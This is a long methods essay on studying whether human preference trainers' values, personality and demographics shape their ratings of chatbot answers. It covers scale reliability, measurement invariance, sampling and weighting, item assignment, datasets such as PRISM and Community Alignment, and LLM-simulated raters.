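The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures what people consider right and wrong, with separate scores for Care, Equality, Proportionality, Loyalty, Authority and Purity. Schwartz's survey covers ten broad life goals, such as power, tradition and benevolence. Big Five tests measure how a person typically behaves, with scores for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A researcher who suspects that agreeable trainers prefer warm answers should use a Big Five test. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is better suited to studying what trainers find offensive.

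Using many scales at once adds less information than it seems to. Li and colleagues asked their raters 60 questions on values, morals, empathy, imagination and familiarity with AI. The resulting 21 scores overlapped so much that the researchers reduced them to three factors, which they call weakly interpretable.

The Cognitive Reflection Test measures whether people check a tempting first answer, so it would suit a study of whether trainers notice mistakes in fluent text. But its questions are famous, and people who take surveys regularly may remember the answers. New questions of the same form avoid this problem.

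Testing expertise is better than relying on self-reports. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* asked three factual questions about AI and counted only people who answered all three correctly as knowledgeable, which groups people who got two right with people who got none. Credentials are a common substitute for testing. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared expert and non-expert raters in MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between model answers, and found that experts favoured the same traits as non-experts, but less strongly. Experts may pay more attention to substance than to style, but the same pattern would appear if they were just less consistent.

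### Beliefs compared with group labels

The clearest evidence that attitudes can be more informative than demographics comes from research on toxic language. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 social-media posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were anti-Black, five used African American English and five contained swearing. The raters then answered questions on seven attitudes, including free speech, empathy and the harm of hate speech. One scale measured racist beliefs with statements such as the claim that discrimination is no longer a problem in the United States.

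For the anti-Black posts, raters who scored higher on racist beliefs saw much less racism (a correlation of −0.57). Ratings of racism also correlated with the belief that hate speech is harmful (0.53) and with conservative politics (−0.44). Women's and men's ratings differed by 0.34 standard deviations, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.17. Black and white raters did not differ significantly in their ratings of racism, though Black raters found the posts slightly more offensive.

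Racist beliefs and conservatism correlated at 0.70 among the raters. We can calculate from these figures that the correlation between politics and ratings is only about −0.06 among people with equal scores on racist beliefs, while the correlation between racist beliefs and ratings is still about −0.41 among people with the same politics. The belief scale therefore accounts for most of the link between politics and ratings here, though politics may have shaped the beliefs.

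The scale's task was also easy because its questions closely matched one of the rated posts, which claimed that anti-Black racism isn't a big deal. On posts in African American English, the correlation between racist beliefs and ratings of racism fell to 0.09. For swearing, the best predictor of offensiveness ratings was traditionalism, at 0.25. Attitudes seem to predict ratings mostly when they concern the content being rated, so a study of medical answers would probably need questions about trust in doctors, for example, and learn little from a racism scale.

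Sap and colleagues ran a second study that looked more like ordinary data collection, with 173 people and 571 posts. For anti-Black posts, the associations were in the same direction as in the first study, but weaker and less certain. To save time, the second study kept only one question per attitude, the one that had correlated best with the ratings in the first study. Choosing questions this way favours those that correlated well partly by chance, and that part of the correlation doesn't carry over to new raters. Single questions also have more measurement error than scales made up of several.

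### How error shrinks a correlation

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects lasting differences between people. The rest is error, from misreading, mood or guessing. Researchers estimate reliability by asking the same people twice, or from how well the questions in a scale agree with each other. The usual measure of that agreement is Cronbach's alpha, which for questions on a common footing is

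$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}$$

where $k$ is the number of questions and $\bar r$ is the average correlation between them. The AI risk scale in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* has four questions and an alpha of 0.82, which implies an average correlation of 0.53. If the four questions are equally good, 0.53 is also the reliability of any one of them alone.

Ratings contain error too. Mitic and colleagues showed people each pair of AI answers twice, with the order reversed, and people made the same choice 79.3% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If people's choices divide evenly between the two answers, 79.3% agreement corresponds to a correlation of 0.59 between their first and second choices.

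Error on either side pulls the observed correlation towards zero:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_x \times \text{reliability}_y}$$

Suppose worry about AI truly correlates at 0.40 with choosing the more cautious of two answers. With the four-question scale and a single choice per person, the observed correlation would be $0.40 \times \sqrt{0.82 \times 0.59}$, or 0.28. With only one question, it would be 0.22. To have an 80% chance of detecting the link at the 5% level, a study would need about 50 people if there were no measurement error, 100 with the full scale and 150 with the single question. Recording more choices per person also helps, because an average over many choices is steadier than one choice.

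Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities gives the true correlation, as long as the reliability estimates are accurate. If they are too low, the corrected correlation will be too strong.

Measurement error has more complicated effects when a regression includes several traits. Most people report their party with little error, while a single question about beliefs is noisy. If both are in the same regression, the estimated effect of party will include some of the effect of beliefs. Researchers could then conclude that group membership matters more than attitudes only because they measured attitudes badly.

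### Whether a scale means the same thing in every group

If one trainer always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will rate consistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that consistency checks cannot reveal the difference. When these two trainers disagree about an answer, they may share the same values and disagree only because of the task's wording, which the researcher can fix.

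The same can happen inside a psychological scale. Measurement invariance is the property that a scale works the same way in different groups. The standard model for the answer of person $i$, who belongs to group $g$, to question $k$ is

$$x_{ik} = \tau_{kg} + \lambda_{kg}\,\eta_i + \varepsilon_{ik}$$

- $\eta_i$ is the person's true level of the trait, such as concern for purity.
- $\lambda_{kg}$, the loading, is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit.
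- $\tau_{kg}$, the intercept, is the answer to expect when the trait is at zero.
- $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is error.

A researcher fits this model to all groups at once, first letting the loadings and intercepts differ between groups, then forcing the loadings to be equal, then forcing the intercepts to be equal too. If the fit gets clearly worse at some step, the scale is not equivalent across groups at that level.

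| Level | What is equal in all groups | What a researcher may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Same structure (configural) | Which questions belong to which trait | Only whether the trait takes the same form |
| Same loadings (metric) | Also how strongly each answer follows the trait | How closely the trait goes with something else, such as harsher ratings |
| Same intercepts (scalar) | Also where each answer starts | The groups' average scores |

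One purity question asks whether people should treat the human body like a temple. People in a religious group may agree because they know the phrase from scripture. If that adds half a point to their answers at every level of concern for purity, the group's average on this question will be half a point too high, but members who care more about purity will still score higher than those who care less. The question then has equal loadings across groups but unequal intercepts. The researcher can compare correlations between groups, but can compare averages only if enough other questions have equal intercepts to make the comparison without this one.

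### Moral foundations in 21 countries

Davani and colleagues had 4,309 people rate social-media comments for offensiveness and then fill in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire-2, all in English. Each person rated 35 comments, plus five harmless ones as an attention check. On a scale starting at zero for "not offensive at all", average ratings ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and the Chinese-influenced countries of East Asia to 1.19 in Arab countries. But region explained only 0.7% of the variance in ratings and country 2.9%, while differences between individuals explained 39.5%.

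Moral values accounted for part of the difference in offensiveness ratings between regions. Regions with higher scores for Care and Purity rated comments as more offensive, and both foundations passed a statistical test for mediation. The estimated effects were small, at −0.034 for Care and −0.007 for Purity, while regional average ratings differed by up to 0.39. Because this analysis compares average moral scores, it requires equal intercepts across regions, but the paper reports no test of invariance.

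The analysis of individuals is more reliable because it compared each person with the average of their own country, which removes a country's habit of agreeing with a particular statement. People one point above their national average on Care rated comments 0.14 higher, and people one point above it on Purity rated them 0.05 higher. These effects are modest, since ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2 or more. The national averages had no significant effect, but with only 21 countries the estimates are too imprecise to rule one out. For Care, the national estimate was 0.27, larger than the individual one.

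The study also tested whether raters in different regions disagreed only because they understood the word "offensive" differently. Half the raters received a definition of extremely offensive language. Regional differences were somewhat smaller among them, but still clear.

### Rating habits and anchoring vignettes

A response style is a habit of using a scale in a certain way regardless of the question. Some people agree with almost any statement, some choose extreme answers and some stay near the middle. If these habits differ between groups, they produce false differences in average scores.

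Response habits can also create false correlations. A person who tends to choose high numbers will score high on Care and rate comments as more offensive, even if the two are unrelated. This may explain part of Davani and colleagues' results, but probably not all of them, because the same habit should have raised the other four moral scores too, and those did not explain the regional gap.

Simple precautions can limit the effect of people's answering habits. The AI risk scale consists of four statements that AI is dangerous, so anyone who tends to agree with every statement looks worried, and this habit also inflates alpha. Mixing in statements that AI is safe would help. Li and colleagues subtracted each rater's average from their answers to the Schwartz survey, which removes a general tendency to call everything important. The resulting scores show only which values a person puts first,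 so they can't show that one group cares more about everything. Mitic and colleagues had people choose between two answers instead of using a number scale, so the only remaining concern is a habit of picking the first or the second.

Anchoring vignettes go further and measure the habit itself. Gary King and colleagues introduced them in a 2004 article on comparing survey answers across cultures. They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to deal with issues that mattered to them. Chinese respondents claimed more say than Mexicans, although Mexico had competitive elections and China didn't. Respondents also rated invented people on the same scale, including a man without clean water who cannot vote and suffers in silence. Many Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. When the researchers scored respondents relative to the invented people,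 Mexicans scored higher than Chinese respondents.

The method could correct trainers' answers to a question such as "How well do you understand AI chatbots?" on a scale from 1 to 5. In this invented example, two trainers also rate Ana, who has twice asked a chatbot for a recipe, and Ben, who uses one daily and knows it can make up sources.

| | Self | Ana | Ben | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | Level with Ben |
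| Trainer 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | Between Ana and Ben |

Trainer 2 gives the higher number but claims less knowledge. The correction works only if people apply the same standard to themselves as to Ana and Ben, and everyone understands the two descriptions in the same way. It can't correct for people who are wrong about themselves. Some respondents will also rate Ana above Ben, which leaves their own position unclear.

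Researchers could apply the same idea to the rating task itself by having every trainer judge the same few answers. Whether a trainer's rating habit carries over to the trained model depends on how the developer combines the ratings.

### Asking before or after the task

Asking trainers about their identity may influence the ratings they give afterward. Steele and Aronson (1995) found that Black students did worse on a hard verbal test if a form had just asked for their race, though later attempts to reproduce results of this kind have had mixed success. Sheagley and Clifford compared survey experiments in which respondents did or did not answer questions about their own traits beforehand, and found no evidence that the questions altered the effects under study. Their result is reassuring for a researcher testing whether a guideline works differently in two groups, but less so for one measuring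 the gap between the groups' ratings, since the questions could shift ratings without changing the guideline's effect.

Asking the survey questions after the rating task can also bias the answers, because people like to be consistent. In a 1948 experiment by the pollsters Hyman and Sheatsley, 37% of Americans said they would admit communist reporters to the United States, but 73% said so if they were first asked about American reporters in the Soviet Union. Sap and colleagues' raters answered questions about racism just after judging five anti-Black posts. Someone who had called the posts harmless may have felt pressure to say that discrimination is over, which would exaggerate the correlation of −0.57.

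Questions about facts such as year of birth can safely come after the rating task, because the task can't change those facts. Attitudes are more easily swayed, and in an experiment that assigns trainers to different instructions, an attitude measured afterwards may partly be a result of the instructions. Davani and colleagues gave half their raters a definition of offensive language before anyone saw the moral questionnaire, although the definition is unlikely to have changed many answers about loyalty or purity.

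Separate sessions solve most of this. Li and colleagues collected demographics in an earlier qualification task, but asked their 60 psychological questions just before the ratings, with a two-minute break in between. A gap of several days would be better, though some people may not return. If there is only one session, a researcher can randomise whether the questions or the ratings come first, as with the reminders of party described earlier, and see how much the order matters.

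### From scales to preferences between chatbot answers

Social media posts differ from chatbot answers, and research connecting psychological scales to AI systems is recent and indirect. *PluriHarms* comes closest to a full study. Its 100 American raters each judged 150 prompts on how harmful it would be for a chatbot to answer them. They saw only the prompts, so the study measures their views on what a chatbot should help with, not which answers they prefer.

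Ten demographic characteristics and the three psychological factors together explained 2.3% of the variance in these ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27%. Li and colleagues call the small figure a systematic signal, since most of the variation comes from the prompts by design. But 100 people is a small sample for that claim. Thirteen random numbers assigned to each person would, on average, explain about 13% of the differences between people. If those differences make up 18% of all the variation in ratings, chance alone would produce the 2.3%. The model behind the 2.3% figure also accounted for repeated ratings of the same prompt but not for repeated ratings by the same person, so it greatly overstates how much evidence 15,000 ratings from 100 people provide about traits.

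Mitic and colleagues asked participants to choose between answers. In one scenario, a user with little in savings wants help writing an immediate resignation letter after a bad day. One answer first walks the user through the finances, and the other writes the letter as requested. The researchers counted choosing the first as favoring helpfulness and choosing the second as favoring autonomy. They used ten such scenarios, one for each pair of five values, to build a profile of each of the 1,649 participants. Safety came first for 33% of them, honesty for 23% and autonomy for 19%.

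The scenarios measure values in the setting where trainers would use them, which no general questionnaire does. But each pair of values has only one scenario, so a person who dislikes being lectured about money gets a point for autonomy that may be a poor guide to how much they value it on other topics. The profile also cannot explain the choices, because it is made from them, so explaining them would take a separate scale or a second set of scenarios.

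*PACIFIC* (2026) has a similar problem with personality. It is a dataset of statements about preferences, each with Big Five scores. Under its scoring rules, a preference for guarantees and comfort scores high on neuroticism, and a preference for blunt truth scores low. Because the scores are based on a theory about what neurotic people want, they can't be used to test whether neurotic trainers choose comforting answers.

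An open question can pick up concerns that no scale covers. PRISM asked 1,500 people in 75 countries to imagine instructing a language model how to behave. Their replies averaged 40 words, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) treats them as whatever was on people's minds at the time, perhaps from recent news. Such replies can suggest good ideas for a scale, but they are a poor way to rank trainers because someone who doesn't mention honesty may still care about it deeply.

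## Recruiting trainers and choosing what they judge

If the trainers are not typical of their groups, or if each group judges different items, the results can show a gap between groups that background did not cause, or hide a real one. Even a perfect measure of trainers' politics or values would not fix either problem.

### Three kinds of sample

A convenience sample consists of whoever signs up, for instance through Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people for paid studies. A quota sample also consists of volunteers, but the researcher stops accepting people from a group once its quota is full. For a probability sample, the researcher draws people at random from a list of the whole population, such as postal addresses, so everyone has a known chance of being invited. This gives a mathematical basis for generalising to people who didn't take part, though the basis weakens if most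 of those invited refuse. Probability samples are expensive, and the studies of chatbot answers discussed below all relied on volunteers.

Quotas control only the traits the researcher picked. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Community Alignment, a public dataset of preferences between chatbot answers. The researchers hired 3,603 trainers in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a commercial vendor, then selected a subset in each country balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. Of the 350 people in the American subset, about 41% had started or finished a graduate degree, and 34% called themselves left-leaning, while under 15% called themselves right-leaning. A researcher comparing liberals with conservatives would have only about 50 people on the right.

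The vendor had tried to match education too. It mostly invited people in the right proportions, but they did not take up the work in those proportions. Trainers over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by live video call. Trainers had to read the instructions and explain their choices in English, which probably put off less educated people outside the United States. In India, 69% of the full sample was male.

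Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15% of the population are graduates, and that graduates choose the shorter of two answers 60% of the time and everyone else 40%. The population as a whole then chooses the shorter answer 43% of the time. A sample with 41% graduates chooses it 48% of the time, even if it matches the population on gender and age.

A comparison between groups can still be accurate if both groups are unrepresentative in the same way, because the errors cancel. They don't cancel if a platform attracts highly educated liberals but fairly typical conservatives. Volunteers may even be the right people to study if the question is about the composition of the trainer pool, since a developer hires from a vendor's workforce and not from the general public.

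### Weighting and what it costs

The weights that equalised the ages of liberals and conservatives earlier can also match a sample to a whole population. The weight $w_g$ for group $g$ is then

$$w_g = \frac{\text{share of group } g \text{ in the population}}{\text{share of group } g \text{ in the sample}}$$

The effective sample size, the number of unweighted people who would give an equally precise average, measures the loss of precision:

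$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Of the 672 Americans in the full Community Alignment sample, 55 (8%) had no education beyond secondary school. If the true share were, for illustration, 35%, weighting the sample to match would give each of those 55 people a weight of about 4.3 and everyone else a weight of about 0.7. The effective sample size would fall from 672 to 344, and standard errors would rise by 40%. Any calculation of how many trainers to recruit should use the effective size.

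Weighting also assumes that those 55 people resemble the people they represent, most of whom would never sign up to compare chatbot answers. No formula can check this assumption. Selecting a balanced subset, as Zhang and colleagues did, relies on the same assumption and also discards participants, which reduced the French sample from 505 to 225.

### Who judges which items

There are three basic ways to give items to trainers. In this invented grid, items 1 to 3 are about job applications and items 4 to 6 are about abortion.

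| Trainer | Same items for everyone | Random subsets of a common set | Each group's own items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 4, 6 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Liberal 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Conservative 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 3, 4 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Conservative 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 |

Imagine that the model writes good job applications and evasive answers about abortion, so that every trainer, liberal or conservative, gives items 1 to 3 a score of 80 and items 4 to 6 a score of 60. With separate items, liberals average 80 and conservatives 60. The 20-point gap comes entirely from the topics. If the groups differ by the same amount on every item, then

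$$\text{observed gap} = \text{gap on shared items} + (\bar q_a - \bar q_b)$$

where $\bar q_a$ and $\bar q_b$ are the average scores that a typical trainer would give to the items each group judged. The second term is zero when everyone judges the same items. With random subsets it is zero on average, and the researcher can make it exactly zero by sending each item to equal numbers from each group, as in the grid. With separate items, even a very large sample leaves it in place.

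Giving every trainer the same items makes disagreement easy to see, but people tire, so the set has to be small and the results may not hold for other items. Giving each trainer a random subset covers more items, but each item gets fewer judgements. Ali and colleagues gave each person five of their 1,761 items, which left about 3.1 raters per item. At that rate, if a group makes up a fifth of the trainers, about half the items will have no rater from that group. This design can estimate an average gap between groups, but it can't show which answers they disagree about. All the items also concerned gender, so the gaps might differ on other topics.

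### PRISM: letting people choose the topic

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, let 1,500 participants talk to chatbots about whatever they liked. The researchers recruited them through Prolific in late 2023 and paid £9 an hour for a task that took about 70 minutes. Americans and Britons came from samples that Prolific matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, the researchers set up a separate study in each country that had eligible workers, capped each study at 100 places, and balanced gender where they could. Participants had to be fluent in English.

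After the survey, each participant was asked to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two on something connected to their values, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models, drawn at random from 21, answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and showed no numbers, then continued with the model they rated highest. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers.

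The sample is more diverse than earlier ones, but nearly half the participants lived in the United States or Britain, 65% were white and 59% had a university degree. Some regions are represented mostly by one country. Of the 50 people born in the Middle East, 47 were born in Israel, and 91 of the 118 born in Africa were from South Africa, so "participants born in Africa" is a poor label for a culture. The sample includes 31 Muslims and five Hindus, and five people are too few to show how Hindus judge chatbots.

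Because people chose their own topics, Kirk and colleagues could study who asks about what. They sorted the opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted the choice. About 11% of the links were statistically significant, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, older people talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. Still, most clusters of similar messages came from people of mixed backgrounds.

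These differences matter because how highly people rank a model can depend on the topic. Participants ranked the model zephyr-7b highly in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while the reverse was true of claude-2. Two groups with identical tastes could therefore seem to prefer different models just because one group chose controversial topics more often.

Rankings also varied by region. One Llama model fell seven places among participants born in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven among those born in Africa. But PRISM has only 60 participants born in Asia, and Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 people gave no clear order among the top ten models, so most of a seven-place change could be noise.

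In another analysis, different panels picked their favourite model, and the researchers measured how well each choice suited other people. Small panels more often picked a poor model. All-male panels tended to pick models that suited everyone else less well than a representative panel's picks. A panel of 100 white Americans chose models that suited the American sample as a whole slightly better than a representative panel's choices did, but suited non-white participants worse. A representative panel has a built-in advantage here, since some of its members may belong to the group whose satisfaction is being measured. The panels also chose between finished models, so the analysis can't show what would happen if each panel trained one.

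Because PRISM's participants chose what to talk about, the conversations were realistic and the judgements came from people who cared about the question. But hardly any two people judged the same answers. A few happened to send similar messages. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked some version of "Does God exist?". In such cases people still disagreed about the answers. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say why two people's preferences differ when topics, models and random variation in the answers all change at once. A researcher who wants both realism and a clean comparison can have each trainer judge a common set first and then hold free conversations, as Community Alignment did.

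### When all the answers are alike

Even when all trainers judge the same items, their choices will show no difference between groups if the answers hardly differ. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If a model produces four secular answers, religious and non-religious trainers can only choose between them on details that neither group cares much about.

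The Bradley–Terry formula from earlier makes the point exactly. Let $v(y)$ be how religious answer $y$ is, and let $w_g$ be how much group $g$ values that. If the answers are otherwise equal, group $g$ prefers A to B with probability

$$P_g(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(w_g\,[v(A) - v(B)]\big)$$

Suppose $w_g$ is $1$ for religious trainers and $-1$ for secular ones. If two answers differ by 2 in religiousness, religious trainers choose the more religious one 88% of the time and secular trainers choose it 12% of the time. If the answers differ by only 0.1, the figures are 52.5% and 47.5%. The trainers are equally divided in both cases, but the division barely appears in the data when the answers are so similar in religiousness.

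Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people through the polling company YouGov, 3,000 in each of the five countries, to find out whether real models leave out what people want. The samples matched the national populations on age, gender, education and region, and on race in the United States. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast, and chose among four answers. One was a model's ordinary answer, and the other three came from a set written to vary along one dimension of values, with one answer at each end and a balanced one.

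Most of the requests used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from a worldwide survey of values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. In every country, people's average choices centred near the balanced answer and spread in all directions. The two dimensions explained little of the difference between countries, so most disagreement was between people in the same country.

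The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models and had another model, GPT-4o, place the answers on the same scales. In English, nearly all the models fell on the secular and self-expressive side, which contained only 41% of the people's scores.

Some of the mismatch may come from the method. The main analysis left out every case where someone chose the ordinary answer, which removed many of the cases where people were happy with what models normally write. Each person's score is also based on few choices, roughly seven per dimension if the two were equally common. If someone picked at random among the three written answers, their score would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, so part of the spread among people is noise. But neither problem explains why 21 models from different developers ended up on the same side.

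The usual way to produce candidate answers is to run the model several times independently. Sets of four answers made this way contained a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average, and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Increasing the randomness didn't reliably help, because it changed the words more than the values. Asking one model to write four answers together that represent diverse values raised the two figures to 60% and 53%. Zhang and colleagues call this method negatively correlated sampling, because once one answer in the set is secular, another like it becomes less likely.

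To test the effect on training, they used opening messages from PRISM. GPT-4o acted as a trainer with a fixed preference, such as always choosing the more traditional answer, and the researchers tuned Llama models on its choices. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged the tuned 8-billion-parameter model more traditional than the original. A result of 50% means training changed nothing.

| Source of the candidate answers | Tuned model judged more traditional |
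|---|---|
| One model, independent answers | 49% |
| PRISM's original answers from 21 models | 56% |
| One model, answers written together | 81% |

These results come from models trained first to imitate the chosen answers and then with DPO. Other methods and values mostly showed the same pattern. No human groups took part, and a trainer who applies one value without exception is easier to learn from than any real person. But the experiment does show that a null result can come from the answers trainers are asked to judge. If models trained on PRISM ratings from two groups behave alike, the groups may agree, or they may never have seen answers they would have disagreed about.

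An experiment with deliberately varied answers may overstate how much recruitment changes a commercial model, because developers who sample answers in the usual way give trainers little to disagree about. Running the experiment with both kinds of answers would show how much the effect of trainers' backgrounds depends on the answers they judge.

Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons. At the start of each conversation, trainers chose among four answers, three written together and one written in the usual way. They relied on their own opinions, without a company guideline. The median trainer made 67 comparisons. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare trainers on the same answers, which PRISM rarely allows.

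### Inattentive trainers, chatbots and bots

Paid trainers have a reason to rush, so Zhang and colleagues mixed in tests where only one answer was relevant. For example, a request for a school science essay might come with one essay, a recipe, a joke and a message about booking a cruise. They removed trainers who failed two or more of these tests. Across the project, they removed over 350 people who had failed several quality checks.

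Like the entry test in the earlier example, such rules can remove more people from one group than from another. In an invented example, a careful native speaker fails each of ten checks 3% of the time, and an equally careful trainer with weaker English fails each one 8% of the time. A rule that removes anyone who fails two or more checks would exclude about 3% of the first group and 19% of the second. Checking written explanations carries a similar risk. Community Alignment, for example, required explanations in English even from people who judged answers in Hindi or Italian. A study should report exclusions by group and repeat the analysis with the excluded people put back.

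Trainers may also let a chatbot do the work. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used a language model when asked to summarise medical abstracts. Trainers are less tempted to use one when they only have to click on the better of two answers. But if the same chatbot makes a share $m$ of the judgements in each group, the measured gap between the groups shrinks to $(1-m)$ times its real size. At the rates in that study, a real gap of 15 points would be measured as 8 to 10 points.

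Kirk and colleagues asked participants not to use language models and said they would not pay those who did. They inspected 100 of the participants' texts and judged none to be machine-written. Even if they judged all 100 correctly, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The rate could be higher, because people are not very good at spotting machine-written text.

Fully automated respondents are worse, because they can fake the background as well as the judgement. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that adopts a demographic identity, remembers its earlier answers and fills in surveys by itself. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. It could also guess a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that supported it. In a study of background, a program that claims to be a 60-year-old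 conservative would give the answers a language model predicts for such a person, and might produce the gap the researcher expected. Attention checks catch careless people but do little to stop such programs. Confirming identity, by video call or through a panel that recruits by post, is safer but makes anonymity harder to promise.

### Pay, consent and group labels

Pay affects who takes part and how hard they work. The vendor for Community Alignment set rates between $28 and $90 an hour according to country and education, so a difference between trainers with and without degrees might partly reflect their pay. A study of background should pay every group within a country the same rate for the same task.

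Researchers should tell people before they agree to take part that their judgements may train a model, as Ali and colleagues did. Participants in PRISM could decline any demographic question and had 14 days to withdraw their data. Withdrawal becomes much harder after that, because even if researchers delete a record, they can't recall copies that others have downloaded or easily remove its influence from a trained model.

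Group labels make people easier to identify. PRISM replaced names with codes, but its records combine personal details with conversations about abortion, religion and disputes at work. Outside the United States and Britain, it has about 770 people spread over 36 countries. Splitting them by country, six age bands and two genders gives 432 groups that average fewer than two people each. Kirk and colleagues ban attempts to identify participants but admit that the risk remains. It is safer to publish broad categories and release the detailed labels only to researchers who sign an agreement.

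### Replacing recruits with language models

Researchers might try to avoid these recruitment difficulties by telling a language model to answer as, say, a Black woman with a college degree. Two studies from 2026 compared such simulated trainers with real ones, mostly on how offensive they found a text.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters. The models rated the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments on five-point scales, and the researchers compared their answers with the ratings of 971 people. They scored the match between a model's probabilities $p$ for the five points and a group's actual ratings $q$ as

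$$s = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{EMD}(p, q)}{4}$$

The earth mover's distance (EMD) is the amount of probability that must be moved to turn $p$ into $q$, multiplied by the number of points it moves. A perfect match scores 1. The measure picks up differences that averages miss. For one comment, men's and women's ratings had the same average, but men's clustered in the middle while women's were spread towards both ends.

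With no group in the prompt, all the models matched white, college-educated raters best. For models tuned to follow instructions, naming a group changed the match very little on average, because it raised the match in some cases and lowered it in others. On offensiveness, telling these models to answer as a Black person lowered their match with Black raters by 0.074, and telling them to answer as a Black woman lowered it by 0.087. Untuned models matched nearly every group slightly better when the prompt named it, but they matched people less well to begin with.

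The next table shows what went wrong with the offensiveness ratings, which run from 0 to 1. The middle column shows how far each group's real ratings were from the overall human average, and the last column shows how much naming the group changed the instruction-tuned models' ratings.

| Group | Real difference | Shift in the models |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
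| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

A researcher who used these models in place of human raters would conclude that women are noticeably more easily offended than men, although the real raters hardly differed. The gap between Black and white raters would appear about 50% larger than it really was. The models reproduce common beliefs about who takes offence, and a study of background is meant to test those beliefs.

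Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, reach a more favourable view. They used three datasets of offensiveness and safety judgements and prompted nine models, some commercial. Adding a person's demographic profile raised the accuracy of predicting that person's judgement only from 58.7% to 58.9%, where chance is 50%. Predictions of group averages improved a little more. When the model also reasoned about the profile, the rank correlation between predicted and real averages rose from 0.27 to 0.30. For the whole population, the correlation rose from 0.43 to 0.54.

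Their explanation is that individual quirks affect judgements much more than demographics do. No single characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in judgements of the same text. If quirks are independent between people, their contribution to the error is inversely proportional to the number of people, but any systematic effect of the group remains however many people are added.

That argument is sound, but the results support simulated groups less than they appear to. The biggest gain was in predicting the population as a whole, which doesn't require getting any difference between groups right. Even the group scores can improve if a profile moves all predictions closer to the human average. For example, Occhipinti and colleagues found that their models rated emails as less polite than people did, and that adding almost any profile improved the match by raising the ratings.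 But only five of the eleven profiles they examined moved the ratings in the direction that group actually differed.

Both studies used short texts and mostly small or mid-sized models, so larger models might do better with pairs of chatbot answers. A researcher could check by collecting real judgements from each group on some of the items and comparing the simulated gap with the real one. Until a model passes that check for the groups and topics being studied, simulated trainers are useful mainly for trial runs, such as testing whether the analysis code can recover a gap the researcher has planted in the data.

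## Do people of different backgrounds rate the same answers differently?

On average, people of different backgrounds rate the same answers differently, but in most studies the gap between groups is small compared with the differences among people in the same group. To establish either point, a researcher needs many people to rate the same answers, and an analysis that separates differences between raters from differences between answers.

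### Many raters, many items

If 400 trainers each rate the same 50 answers, the study has 20,000 ratings but only 400 people. Ratings from the same person tend to be similar because some people are stricter than others, and ratings of the same answer tend to be similar because some answers are worse. Ordinary regression assumes each rating comes from a new person judging a new answer, so it makes estimates of group differences look far more certain than they are.

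A mixed model allows for both kinds of resemblance. It describes the rating of trainer $i$ on item $j$ as

$$y_{ij} = \alpha + \beta G_i + u_i + v_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

- $G_i$ is 1 if the trainer belongs to the group of interest and 0 if not.
- $\alpha$ is the average rating in the reference group, and $\beta$ is the gap between the groups.
- $u_i$ is how much higher this trainer rates than others in the same group.
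- $v_j$ is how much higher this item scores than the average item.
- $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever remains, such as this person's reaction to this particular item, a slip or a passing mood.

Statisticians call $u_i$ and $v_j$ random terms because the model treats the trainers and items as draws from larger populations and estimates how widely each varies. The gap $\beta$ is statistically clear only if it is larger than the spread among trainers would be likely to produce between two random sets of people.

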